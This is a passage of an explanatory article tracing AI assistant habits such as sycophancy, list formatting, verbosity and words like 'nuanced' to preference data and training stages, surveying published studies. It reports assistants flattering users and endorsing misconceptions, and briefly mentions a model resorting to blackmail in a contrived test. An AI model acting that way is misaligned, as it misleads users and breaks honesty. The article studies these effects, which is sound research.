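# Tracing the habits of AI assistants back to preference data

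## How a rater's choice can become a model's habit

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, which are programs that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using probabilities learned from existing text. Their answers share habits of style that regular users soon recognise. Much of the research into where these habits come from concerns one part of training, in which people or other models compare answers and the developer trains the assistant to write more like the preferred ones.

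Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. A plain answer would be "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, eleven for a hard one." An assistant might write this instead:

> Great question! Timing really is the secret to a good egg.
>
> - **Soft yolk:** 7 minutes
> - **Hard yolk:** 11 minutes
>
> In short, go for 7 minutes if you like it soft and 11 if you like it hard.

Both answers contain the same two facts, but the longer one adds a compliment, a bulleted list with bold labels, and a closing summary of that two-line list. A mannerism, or habit, is a recurring feature that the task did not call for, such as these additions, pet words or needless length. A nine-step recipe does call for a list, so a list there is not a mannerism. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) similarly compares two answers about sleep, one a single sentence typical of an early model and the other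 a modern page of headings, numbered tips and a rule in bold. Lambert credits the difference largely to training on human preferences. That is the usual explanation, and testing it requires knowing what happens before and during that training.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. The resulting base model continues text but does not yet answer questions. In Lambert's example, the base model Llama 3.1 405B receives the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, gambling law and the calendar. A model that has been through the later stages of training replies in two sentences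 and stops.

Midtraining continues the same training on a smaller, selected body of text. Developers use the word loosely, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out, and the data often includes material already written as instructions and answers. The Allen Institute for AI, which releases all the training data for its Olmo models, included such material deliberately. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 100 billion tokens of midtraining after up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining.

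Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example answers. For the chat version of Olmo 3, the examples covered about 2.15 million prompts. Other models wrote many of the answers, and the team replaced old ones from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar process for ChatGPT, with SFT examples from both people and existing models.

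Preference training usually comes next. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The person who chooses is called a rater, and can be a paid worker or an ordinary user. A language model that a developer prompts to choose in a person's place is called an AI judge. Developers can use the pairs to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. They can also train the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, using a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Olmo 3's chat model had a DPO stage with about 260,000 prompts, followed by RL.

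Training stages and their order vary. K2-Horizon's largest model went from midtraining to RL in five separate domains, with automatic verifiers scoring the outcomes. The team then merged the five resulting models and finished with SFT. Nobody compares two chat answers in that outline. The team did briefly train two of the smaller models on preference pairs, but it made those pairs from the models' own repetitive loops, to stop the looping.

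### From a choice to a score

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons. Each answer has a score s, and the chance that answer A beats answer B is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater has a one-half chance of preferring either one. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

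If raters compare many pairs like the two egg answers, alike in content, and choose the decorated version 65 times in 100, the best-fitting gap is 0.62, since 1 / (1 + e^(−0.62)) is about 0.65. This turns a mild preference, which about a third of the choices went against, into a fixed bonus for compliments, lists and summaries.

The pairs can't show which of the three earned the bonus, because the three always appeared together. Real pairs are harder to interpret, since the answers also differ in accuracy and completeness, and the record shows only which answer won. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls this causal ambiguity. A Bradley-Terry model compensates by pooling many similar pairs, so it tends to pick up whatever surface feature goes along with winning.

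DPO uses the same formula with a different score. To score an answer, it divides the answer's probability under the model being trained by its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, takes the logarithm, and multiplies by a constant that controls how far the model may drift from that copy. Each update raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, and the effect is stronger when the rejected answer currently scores higher. Lambert stresses that DPO still learns a reward model, though an implicit one. It therefore remains unclear which qualities of the chosen answer made the rater prefer it.

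### Where a habit can enter

A model can pick up a habit at six or more points in this process: the pool of answers being compared, the raters' taste, the written criteria, the reward model's errors, the RL or DPO step, and the reuse of model-written answers in later training.

It is easy to overlook how the pool of candidate answers shapes a model's habits. For part of their preference data, Ettinger and colleagues used no judge. They took the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B, on the assumption that the large model answers better. The large model also writes more. In a fifth of the pairs, the chosen answer was longer by more than 564 tokens, which is several paragraphs. If a model learns wordiness from these pairs, it does so because of how the team assembled them, not because of a rater's taste. The pool also limits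 what preference training can remove. If every answer in it opens with a compliment, no choice between two answers can count against the compliment.

Most people first think of raters' taste as the explanation. Lambert lists sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy), verbosity and formatting habits among the biases of preference data. According to Lambert, sycophancy often reflects something in people that nobody thinks to mention in the instructions to raters. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with asking whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers, since that is the person the answers flatter. Ordinary users judge answers to their own prompts when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI concedes that such feedback can favour agreeable replies.

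Paid raters and AI judges also work from a rubric, the written criteria for a good answer. If the rubric rewards thoroughness, long answers could win even when raters find them tedious, and the data would look the same as if the raters preferred length. Lambert considers it an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values, so we could not tell how much a rubric shaped the result even if it were published.

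A reward model can also learn a preference its raters don't have. If raters care only about accuracy, but the more careful answers in the dataset happen to use lists, the reward model may learn to give higher scores to answers with lists. The raters didn't prefer lists and the rubric never mentioned them, so the error lies in how the reward model inferred the raters' preferences from their choices.

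The training step can then add distortions. RL can turn a modest difference in score into a large difference in how often a habit appears. When a developer combines several reward signals, their relative weights matter too. OpenAI said that a set of changes in April 2025, including a new signal from user feedback, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. DPO only has to widen the gap between two answers, and Lambert notes that in practice the probability of both often falls, with the rejected one's falling further. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to text found in neither answer. If they are right, a habit could grow during DPO without appearing in any pair.

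Finally, answers written by one model become training data for the next. If preference training strengthens a habit in an older model, SFT examples written by that model can pass the habit to a newer one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit of mentioning goblins that spread this way. AI judges may reinforce such habits, since Lambert reports that models such as GPT-4 favour outputs resembling their own.

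A model may have a habit before preference training, although all six points assume that preference training produced it at some stage. The model could have picked it up in pretraining, since web pages are full of lists and people write "great question" to each other. About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining text were synthetic, some of it in the style of SFT examples, so a model today can learn to write like an assistant before any fine-tuning. SFT can teach habits even more directly. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines a version of Google's Gemini with SFT and no preference training, and attributes two of its oddities, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the teacher model behind its SFT data. Neither is a matter of style, but there is no obvious reason why a model couldn't pick up a habit like using bold type in the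 same way.

The SFT explanation also has a problem. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee removed the SFT examples that showed a given behaviour and retrained the model. This barely changed its use of bold formatting or its tendency to tell users that their feelings are valid. The result is equally consistent with a habit that began in pretraining and with one spread so thinly over the remaining examples that no filter catches it.

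Lambert holds that post-training, meaning everything from SFT onward, mostly draws out and amplifies behaviour that the base model is already capable of. On that view, the base model could already write bulleted lists, and the question to test is whether preference data made them more common than they would otherwise have been. A first check is easy when developers release a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage. If bold type is as common after SFT as it is after DPO, the preference pairs did not make it more common.

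### What would count as tracing a habit

Tracing a habit to preference data means showing that the model would have the habit less if the data were different and everything else stayed the same. To trace it to a particular part of the data, such as the rubric, researchers have to show that changing that part alone would have this effect. The published evidence falls into three grades of strength, and little of it meets this standard.

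Correlation is the weakest evidence that a habit came from preference data. Researchers count how often the chosen answer has some feature and the rejected one lacks it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports such counts for 2,500 pairs from a popular collection of preference data. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, that answer was chosen 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. These counts are easy to make, cover data that developers really use, and show that a reward model had the opportunity to learn a habit. They can't show whether an answer was chosen for its list or for something else that came with the list.

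Researchers can isolate the effect of a single habit with altered pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, only in that habit. For a question about the benefits of exercise, one version might list better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood in a sentence, while the other numbers them. A language model asked to add a numbered list will usually change other things as well, so Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrite each answer twice, first to add the habit and then to remove it from the rewritten version. They compare the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that both versions include the side effects of rewriting.

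Because people and reward models can judge the same altered pairs, the method can also distinguish a shared taste from a reward model's error. The reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges in only about 15 percent of cases on lists, but in more than half on jargon. This suggests that people share the preference for lists, while much of the jargon bonus looks like a mistake. That difference can't be seen in the two percentages from the training data. For most of the habits, however, the human judges were recruited from an online panel and were not the raters behind the original data, whose taste may have been different. The altered pairs also don't show whether an assistant trained on a reward model's scores picks up the habit.

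Only retraining can show whether particular preference pairs caused a habit. In an ablation, researchers remove or change part of the training data, train again, and compare the results. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* uses this design to study harmful replies, not style. The company ranked an Olmo 2 model's preference pairs by their suspected contribution to the behaviour, then either deleted the top 30,000 or swapped their chosen and rejected answers. It repeated DPO from the same SFT checkpoint each time, and also retrained on the untouched data for comparison. A fully convincing version would include a run with 30,000 pairs deleted at random, because shrinking the dataset can itself change a model.

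If a habit fades after pairs are deleted, those pairs were helping to sustain it, but if it fades after pairs are swapped, the reversed pairs may simply have trained it away, wherever it came from. The same doubt applies to the remedy that Bharadwaj and colleagues tried, which was to add pairs in which the answer with the habit loses. The reward models' leaning toward the habits shrank, which is evidence that the added pairs reduced it, not that the original pairs caused it. They also retrained only reward models, not an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues come closer to showing a cause in the case of answer length. They dropped chat pairs whose two answers differed by more than 100 tokens, and the model they trained on the rest wrote substantially shorter answers. This filter may also have removed pairs in which the longer answer deserved to win, and scores on mathematics did fall at that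 stage.

Computing time affects which explanations get this kind of test. Pretraining and midtraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, while SFT, DPO and RL together took about nine, including repeated runs. An ablation of the preference data repeats a fraction of those nine days. Testing in the same way whether a habit came from web text would mean repeating most of the 47. Evidence that preference data causes habits will therefore accumulate faster than evidence that web text does, whichever is right.

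## What preference datasets reward

Researchers can look for rewarded habits in preference data without training an assistant. They describe how the two answers in each pair differ, then calculate which differences predict the rater's choice. In the datasets they have studied, raters usually reward lists and headings. Raters are less consistent about tone. A joke or a critical remark helps an answer in some datasets and hurts it in others. All of these studies have difficulty separating the effect of a habit from the quality of the answer, because answers with the habit may also be better.

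### Predicting a rater's choice

An early attempt concerned sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, drew 15,000 pairs at random from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published in 2022. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, including how truthful and how assertive they were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. A feature counted as +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 otherwise. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which chooses a weight for each feature so that the weighted sum predicts the raters' choices as well as possible:

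P(A preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, each φ is a feature's value and each α is its weight. A feature gets a large weight only if it adds something to what the other 22 already predict.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3 percent of held-out choices. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72 percent. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest, and raters also rewarded truthfulness. Training on HH-RLHF therefore pushes a model towards both agreement and truth, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

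This result depends on how GPT-4 classified answers as matching a user's beliefs. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways researchers measure sycophancy and criticizes current research for not checking how people perceive the answers. An accurate reply to a user who is right also matches that user's beliefs, and few people would call it sycophantic.

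### Finding features nobody listed

A regression like this can only test features that somebody thought to include. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) avoids the problem by having a language model read preference pairs and propose principles that would explain the choices. In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues first look for recurring differences between the answers, and only then consider the choices.

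The method first converts each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that similar texts have similar numbers. It then subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. Whatever the answers share, such as their topic, largely cancels out, and the remainder represents how they differ.

People can't interpret those numbers directly, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder on them. It learns to reconstruct each pair's difference using about four of the 32 features it has for the whole dataset. Because there are so few features, each tends to correspond to a contrast that appears in many pairs, such as lists against paragraphs. A feature's value is positive if answer A has more of it and negative if answer B does.

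To name a feature, the researchers show a language model five pairs in which it is strong and ask what distinguishes the two answers. Another model then labels 300 other pairs using only that description. The researchers drop the feature if these labels don't correlate with its actual values more than chance would explain. In an average dataset, about 20 of the 32 features remain. The average correlation is 0.33, so a name like "uses Markdown-style formatting" (simple markup for headings, lists and bold type) is only a rough guide to what a feature captures. Movva and colleagues recommend reading the actual pairs before drawing conclusions.

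The raters' choices come in only at the last step, a separate regression for each feature:

P(A preferred) = σ(a + βz + γℓ)

In this formula, z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count between the answers. Long answers often win, and lists often make answers longer, so the formula includes ℓ to make β measure what the feature predicts when length is held constant. Movva and colleagues report the change in win rate between pairs where answer A has more of the feature and pairs where answer B does. A change of 20 points means the answer with more of the feature wins about 60 times in 100.

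They ran the method on seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. Their results therefore describe preferences in open-ended conversation. The features explain these preferences much better in some datasets than in others. On votes from the website Chatbot Arena, they achieve 93 percent of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, but on HH-RLHF they achieve only 30 percent.

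Another check used Community Alignment, a dataset in which some raters explained their choices. A language model judged that 60 percent of these explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33 percent for randomly chosen inactive features. Across five datasets, 43 of the method's top 50 features predicted choices to a statistically significant degree, compared with 28 of 50 for its predecessor, *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which missed the preference for Markdown on Chatbot Arena.

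### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish between the preferences a dataset can measure and those its raters express. For example, a dataset can measure a preference about tone only if the two answers raters compare sometimes differ in tone, and raters express that preference if tone predicts their choices.

What a preference dataset rewards depends heavily on who or what wrote the answers, as PRISM and Community Alignment show. Both projects gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM collected its answers from 21 language models, which differed in style, tone and willingness to discuss subjects like abortion. Community Alignment used one model and asked it for four answers reflecting diverse values. Its answers are relatively consistent in style and differ more in what they recommend.

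If a habit is missing from the results for a dataset, the raters may not have cared about it, or the answers they compared may not have differed in it. A developer can use the first two steps of the method to check for such differences before paying for any ratings.

### Lists, paragraphs and raters who disagree

Preference datasets reward structured formatting more consistently than any other habit. On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type raise an answer's win rate by 19 points, so the more heavily formatted answer wins about 60 times in 100. On Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers the win rate by 48 points, so the paragraphs win about 26 times in 100. Bharadwaj and colleagues also found a preference for lists in another collection, where they counted 65.5 percent in favor.

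Not all of these lists are mannerisms. One Community Alignment rater, comparing plans for a cycling tour along the Californian coast, explained that "the list format helps me better read and understand the route planned." A list suits a series of daily stops. The win rate combines lists like this with lists that the task didn't call for, and a model trained on the choices could learn to use lists in both situations.

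Raters also differ more on prose in place of a list than on any other feature in the dataset. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate β for each rater, assuming that these values follow a bell curve. For this feature, the curve has a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42, while the next most divisive feature has a standard deviation of 0.22. Raters who prefer paragraphs have a β above zero, and the researchers estimate from the fitted curve that they make up 18 percent of raters.

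The preference varies significantly with raters' age, education and gender. When the researchers adjusted this one feature for each rater, using up to 16 of that person's conversations, they predicted the rater's other choices slightly better. This suggests that at least some of the disagreement comes from lasting differences in taste rather than careless clicking.

A reward model that has no information about the user can't represent the fact that some people like lists and others don't. If it is trained on everyone's choices together, the minority who dislike lists only make the bonus for lists smaller. The assistant may then write lists for those people too.

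### Habits rewarded in one dataset and penalised in another

Raters' preferences about tone vary much more between datasets. The table gives some of the changes in win rate that Movva and colleagues report, in percentage points and with length held constant.

| Feature of the answer | Dataset | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Headings, lists and bold type | Chatbot Arena | +19 |
| Paragraphs instead of bullet points | Community Alignment | −48 |
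| Optimistic framing without criticism | Community Alignment | +12 |
| Informal language or slang | Reddit | +7 |
| Definitive, unqualified answer | Reddit | +8 |
| Neutral, formal tone | PRISM | +9 |
| Definitive opinions instead of neutrality | PRISM | −8 |
| Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | HH-RLHF | −14 |

These features come from separate autoencoders, so features with similar names may differ slightly. For a fairer comparison, the researchers chose a dozen general features and had a language model label them in 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly prefer an informal tone, while in PRISM informality has the largest negative effect of the features compared. Reddit users favour answers that take a critical stance and stress harms, but Community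 Alignment's raters mark them down.

Some of this makes sense given what people were doing. PRISM encouraged its raters to raise contentious topics such as abortion and religion, where a joke is more likely to go over badly. The Reddit pairs are comments on public posts, and the "chosen" comment is the one with many more upvotes. The readers who vote may enjoy criticism of somebody else more than criticism of themselves.

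"Human preference data" is too broad to blame for a flattering or chatty assistant. Training on the Reddit pairs would tend to reduce uncritical optimism, while training on Community Alignment would tend to increase it. Developers often mix several datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways. To trace a particular assistant's habit of tone, researchers would need to know which datasets its developer used and in what proportions.

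### Separating style from the strength of the model

The operators of Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, had a practical reason to study formatting. A visitor to the site enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a score for each model, and ranks the models by score. A model can rise in this ranking by being right more often or by formatting its answers more attractively.

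LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control. It adds four terms to the ranking regression:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁·length + γ₂·lists + γ₃·headers + γ₄·bold)

Here s_A and s_B are the models' scores. Each style term is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, rescaled so the four weights are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so twenty extra tokens matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

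Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. If the units are standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other wins about 56% of the time when the two models are equally strong. An answer one standard deviation ahead on lists wins less than 51% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists cannot be separated from a preference for longer answers.

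The correction lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

These small weights are hard to reconcile with the 19 points that Movva and colleagues found on votes from the same site, since both analyses hold length constant. One possible reason is that style control gives every model its own score. If stronger models also use more Markdown, their extra wins count towards their scores rather than formatting. Movva and colleagues have no term for model strength, so their 19 points could include some of those wins. They also leave out mathematics and coding, and they treat headings, lists and bold type as one feature. It isn't clear how much of the 19 points would remain if their regression included the models' scores.

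A single model wrote all the candidate answers in Community Alignment, so the penalty for paragraphs there can't come from a weaker model's tendency to write prose. That makes the 48 points better evidence of a preference for lists than the 19 points.

In 2025 Arena extended style control to emoji and emotional tone, using a Gemini model to sort answers into five grades from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers beat them 54 percent of the time, probably because some users ask the model to "roast" them. These win rates are not adjusted for which model wrote the answer, but they suggest that a cheerful opening does an assistant little harm with this audience, whereas PRISM's raters preferred a neutral and formal tone.

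Style control is now a routine part of the site. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the rankings, lists the style-controlled version as the default view for text in late October 2026. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which analyzes votes from April to July 2025, reports that the style weights had stayed fairly stable over time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, however, the site found that style affects votes on search answers differently, and it returned its search ranking to the plain formula in August 2025. In May 2026 it added terms for two biases in votes from a new kind of comparison, one toward the answer on the left and the other toward models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns of the conversation. Other rankings also use style control, including the one in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

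The correction changes the ranking but not the votes. Arena publishes some of its conversations and votes for research, according to its *FAQ*. A developer who trains on those votes without making a similar correction also trains on the preference for long, formatted answers.

### When raters wanted something else

A regression controls only for the variables it includes, so both LMSYS and the later analysis of tone describe their results as observational. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step answer to a reasoning problem. The steps make the answer longer and also more likely to be right, so the regression attributes the effect of accuracy to length. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials.

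Such correlations can mislead. On Community Alignment, for example, answers that emphasise the environment have a win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that the environment was usually irrelevant to the user's request. One user asked what to wear to a formal event and received advice about renting clothes and thrift shopping. Another wanted help with a first website and was told about hosting companies that run on renewable energy. The raters seem to have objected to irrelevant advice. They are unlikely to have been hostile to environmentalism, since about three-quarters of them place themselves in the political centre or on the left.

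Something similar could explain part of the penalty for paragraphs. The project asked its model for answers with different values, and some offered cultural or spiritual reflections while others gave practical details. Raters also disliked the reflections. If these were usually written in paragraphs, raters who chose a numbered plan instead may have preferred its content rather than its format.

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure any feature causes raters' choices, but they argue that a model can learn a feature that isn't causal. This is true of reward models, so a regression can identify habits a model might pick up from a dataset even if the features it finds didn't cause the raters' choices. But a developer who wants to remove a habit still needs to know why raters chose the responses that show it. If raters like unnecessary lists, better instructions to raters might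 help. If they like practical advice that happens to come in lists, the instructions are fine, and the developer needs pairs in which the practical answer is in prose.

The same researchers tested whether a reward model learns a correlation in its training data, but they tested this for refusals, not style. Refusing a request lowers an answer's win rate on Chatbot Arena by 31 points, the largest effect they found there, and many of the requests were for sexual or otherwise unsafe content. The researchers trained a reward model on the votes and gave it the safety questions from RewardBench 2, a standard test. It chose correctly 8.9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. A score so far below chance suggests that the model had learned to give safe answers lower scores. The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal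 feature was strongest, and trained again. The safety score rose to 46.2 percent, with no measurable loss on the rest of the test.

### Following up the sycophancy result

After their regression, Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from the data they had analysed. An earlier Claude model wrote up to 32 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest, a procedure called best-of-N sampling. If the reward model favours sycophancy, the chosen answers should become more sycophantic as it has more to choose from.

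When the reward model had more answers to choose from, the selected answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Even so, they were more sycophantic than those the same reward model picked after seeing an opening exchange in which the user asks for the truth. During its actual RL training, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat the mistake about the poem and to give warmer feedback on work that the user claimed to like. Sycophancy was already present when RL began, which Sharma and colleagues take as a sign that pretraining and SFT probably also contribute to it.

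For the other test, they collected 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed each one with answers that corrected it. The reward model preferred the endorsement to a brief correction 95 percent of the time. That figure overstates how much the model favors agreement, because the brief corrections gave no details and the endorsements were elaborate. The researchers had selected each endorsement from 4,096 attempts for its high score on a related reward model. The reward model usually preferred corrections that explained the error, but it still chose the endorsement 45 percent of the time on the most difficult misconceptions.

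Five crowd-workers without internet access also compared each endorsement of a misconception with the full correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. None of them was the user who held the mistaken belief, so the endorsement didn't flatter them. When they chose it, the most likely reason is that they couldn't tell the belief was false. If so, raters' ignorance can introduce sycophancy into preference data even when raters don't care about being agreed with, and collecting more ratings from similar people won't remove it.

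More recently, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined when the behaviour appears, using 13 checkpoints from five families of open models. The habit of abandoning a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every later checkpoint, including those saved after SFT and before any preference training. The models' own preference data therefore can't have introduced the habit at that stage. Preference data could still have introduced it indirectly, if the SFT examples came from an older model that had already learned to give way.

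## What people choose when only the habit differs

Preference datasets don't separate a habit from whatever comes with it, so experimenters also ask people to judge answers whose content is as similar as possible. People rate agreement more highly than criticism, but their preference for the words an assistant uses especially often is so small that it could be chance.

### Words like "nuanced"

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, first looked for words that a model picks up after pretraining. They compared the base version of Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, with the Instruct version, which has also gone through SFT and DPO. They gave each model the first half of 9,853 abstracts of biomedical papers from 2020, before chatbots were common, and had it continue each one.

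The Instruct model used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words and the base model 0.6 times, a rise of over 8,000 percent. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The percentages are so large partly because the base model hardly used these words. A rate of 0.6 per million means one or two occurrences in everything it wrote. Some words are on the list by accident, such as "radar", which the Instruct model repeated from a few abstracts on that subject, but most are not. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used all but one of them more than the human authors had in the real second halves.

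Juzek and Ward then tested whether people like such words. GPT-4o reduced 50 abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 new abstracts from each set. The researchers kept those of 90 to 110 words and threw out any that contained one of 21 notorious AI words, including "delve" and "realm". That left 8,710. They scored each one by adding up a value for every word in it:

word score = (f_Instruct − f_Base) / (10 × f_Base)

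Here f is how often each model uses the word. A word that the Instruct model uses twice as often as the base model adds 0.1 to an abstract's score, while one use of "nuanced" adds 8.3. For each topic, the researchers paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest, then kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps, matching the lengths. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

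Technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries where English is official or widely used, nine-tenths of them in Africa. Each person saw 20 of the pairs and picked the abstract they preferred. Of the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions, 52.4 percent favoured the word-rich version. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a score gap of about 0.10, compared with 0.62 for the decorated egg answer.

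### Is 52.4 percent different from half?

Juzek and Ward report that a split this uneven would be unlikely if people had no preference (p < 0.01). Their test treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, but they came from about 213 people judging the same 30 pairs. If a few of the word-rich abstracts happened to be better written, hundreds of ratings would favor them for that reason alone.

They also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, and estimated the preference at 0.524, with a z-value of 33.2. That z-value tests whether the preference differs from zero, but the question is whether it differs from one half. The implied standard error is about 0.016, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors from an even split, which isn't significant by the usual standard.

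The researchers excluded 187 of the 400 people, most of them for missing an instruction hidden in the text to click a particular button. This is less worrying than it sounds. They say the rate is normal for online studies, and removing people who click at random should make a real preference easier to detect. But Juzek and Ward suspect that hurried raters treat certain words as a sign of quality. If they are right, some of the people excluded for answering too fast were behaving like the raters the experiment was meant to imitate.

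The way Juzek and Ward chose the pairs probably exaggerates the preference. They paired the two extremes of several hundred drafts, and few pairs in an ordinary dataset would differ as much in vocabulary. The two abstracts in a pair are also separate drafts from the same keywords, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues had people judge rewrites of a single answer. One draft may therefore explain the findings better or read more smoothly, though Juzek and Ward looked for such differences and saw no clear pattern.

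The pairs containing "nuanced" are a problem for the hypothesis. That word adds so much to the score that these pairs had much wider score gaps than the rest, yet people chose the word-rich version only 46.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.5 percent in the other pairs. If people simply liked these words, their preference should not reverse where the gap is widest. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after collecting the data, and they suggest that people may have seen "nuanced" as typical of AI.

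Even a firm preference for the overused words wouldn't prove that preference training caused the overuse, because the comparison of the two models can't separate its effects from those of SFT. Juzek and Ward reply that SFT isn't known to cause word overuse. That is a weak defence because few people have checked, and SFT examples written by an older model could easily pass on its vocabulary. Juzek and Ward name Olmo as a good candidate for further work, and counting "nuanced" in the output of its SFT and DPO checkpoints would show which stage made the word more common.

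### Why "delve" lost

An earlier experiment by the same researchers seems to suggest the opposite. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) starts with 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts since 2020 for no obvious reason. "Delves", for example, had gone from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words.

In one study, ChatGPT wrote two abstracts for the same paper, one with at least three of the words under study and one with none. 201 people in India were shown 30 such pairs. The 607 usable ratings slightly favoured the versions without the words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174).

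The results behind that average differed by whether the word-rich abstract used "delve" in its first sentence. It did in half the pairs, and there about 58 percent of ratings favored the other version. In the remaining pairs, the word-rich abstract was preferred about 52 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance in so small a sample but very close to the figure in the later study.

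Both results can be true if people mildly like impressive vocabulary until they recognise it as a machine's. By 2024, "delve" was a well-known joke about ChatGPT. The later study removed the best-known words and found a preference for vocabulary that fewer people would have recognised as a machine's. "Nuanced", which it failed to remove, was again unpopular.

The two studies also produced their texts differently. In 2024 the researchers told ChatGPT which words to use, whether or not they suited the paper. They now think this was a mistake, because an abstract gets worse if it has to include "surpasses" when the paper has no such result to report. In 2025 they chose among drafts that Llama had written without required words.

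There is therefore no direct evidence on whether people liked "delve", the most famous pet word, before it had a reputation. The 2024 raters disliked it, and the 2025 raters never saw it. People who chose between answers in 2022 may well have liked it, but researchers can no longer be sure of recruiting raters who don't know its reputation.

### Confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had already found something similar for tone. They gave five models hidden instructions to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to answer in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", or to use complex or simple language. One group of people rated the quality of the 1,500 answers, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were.

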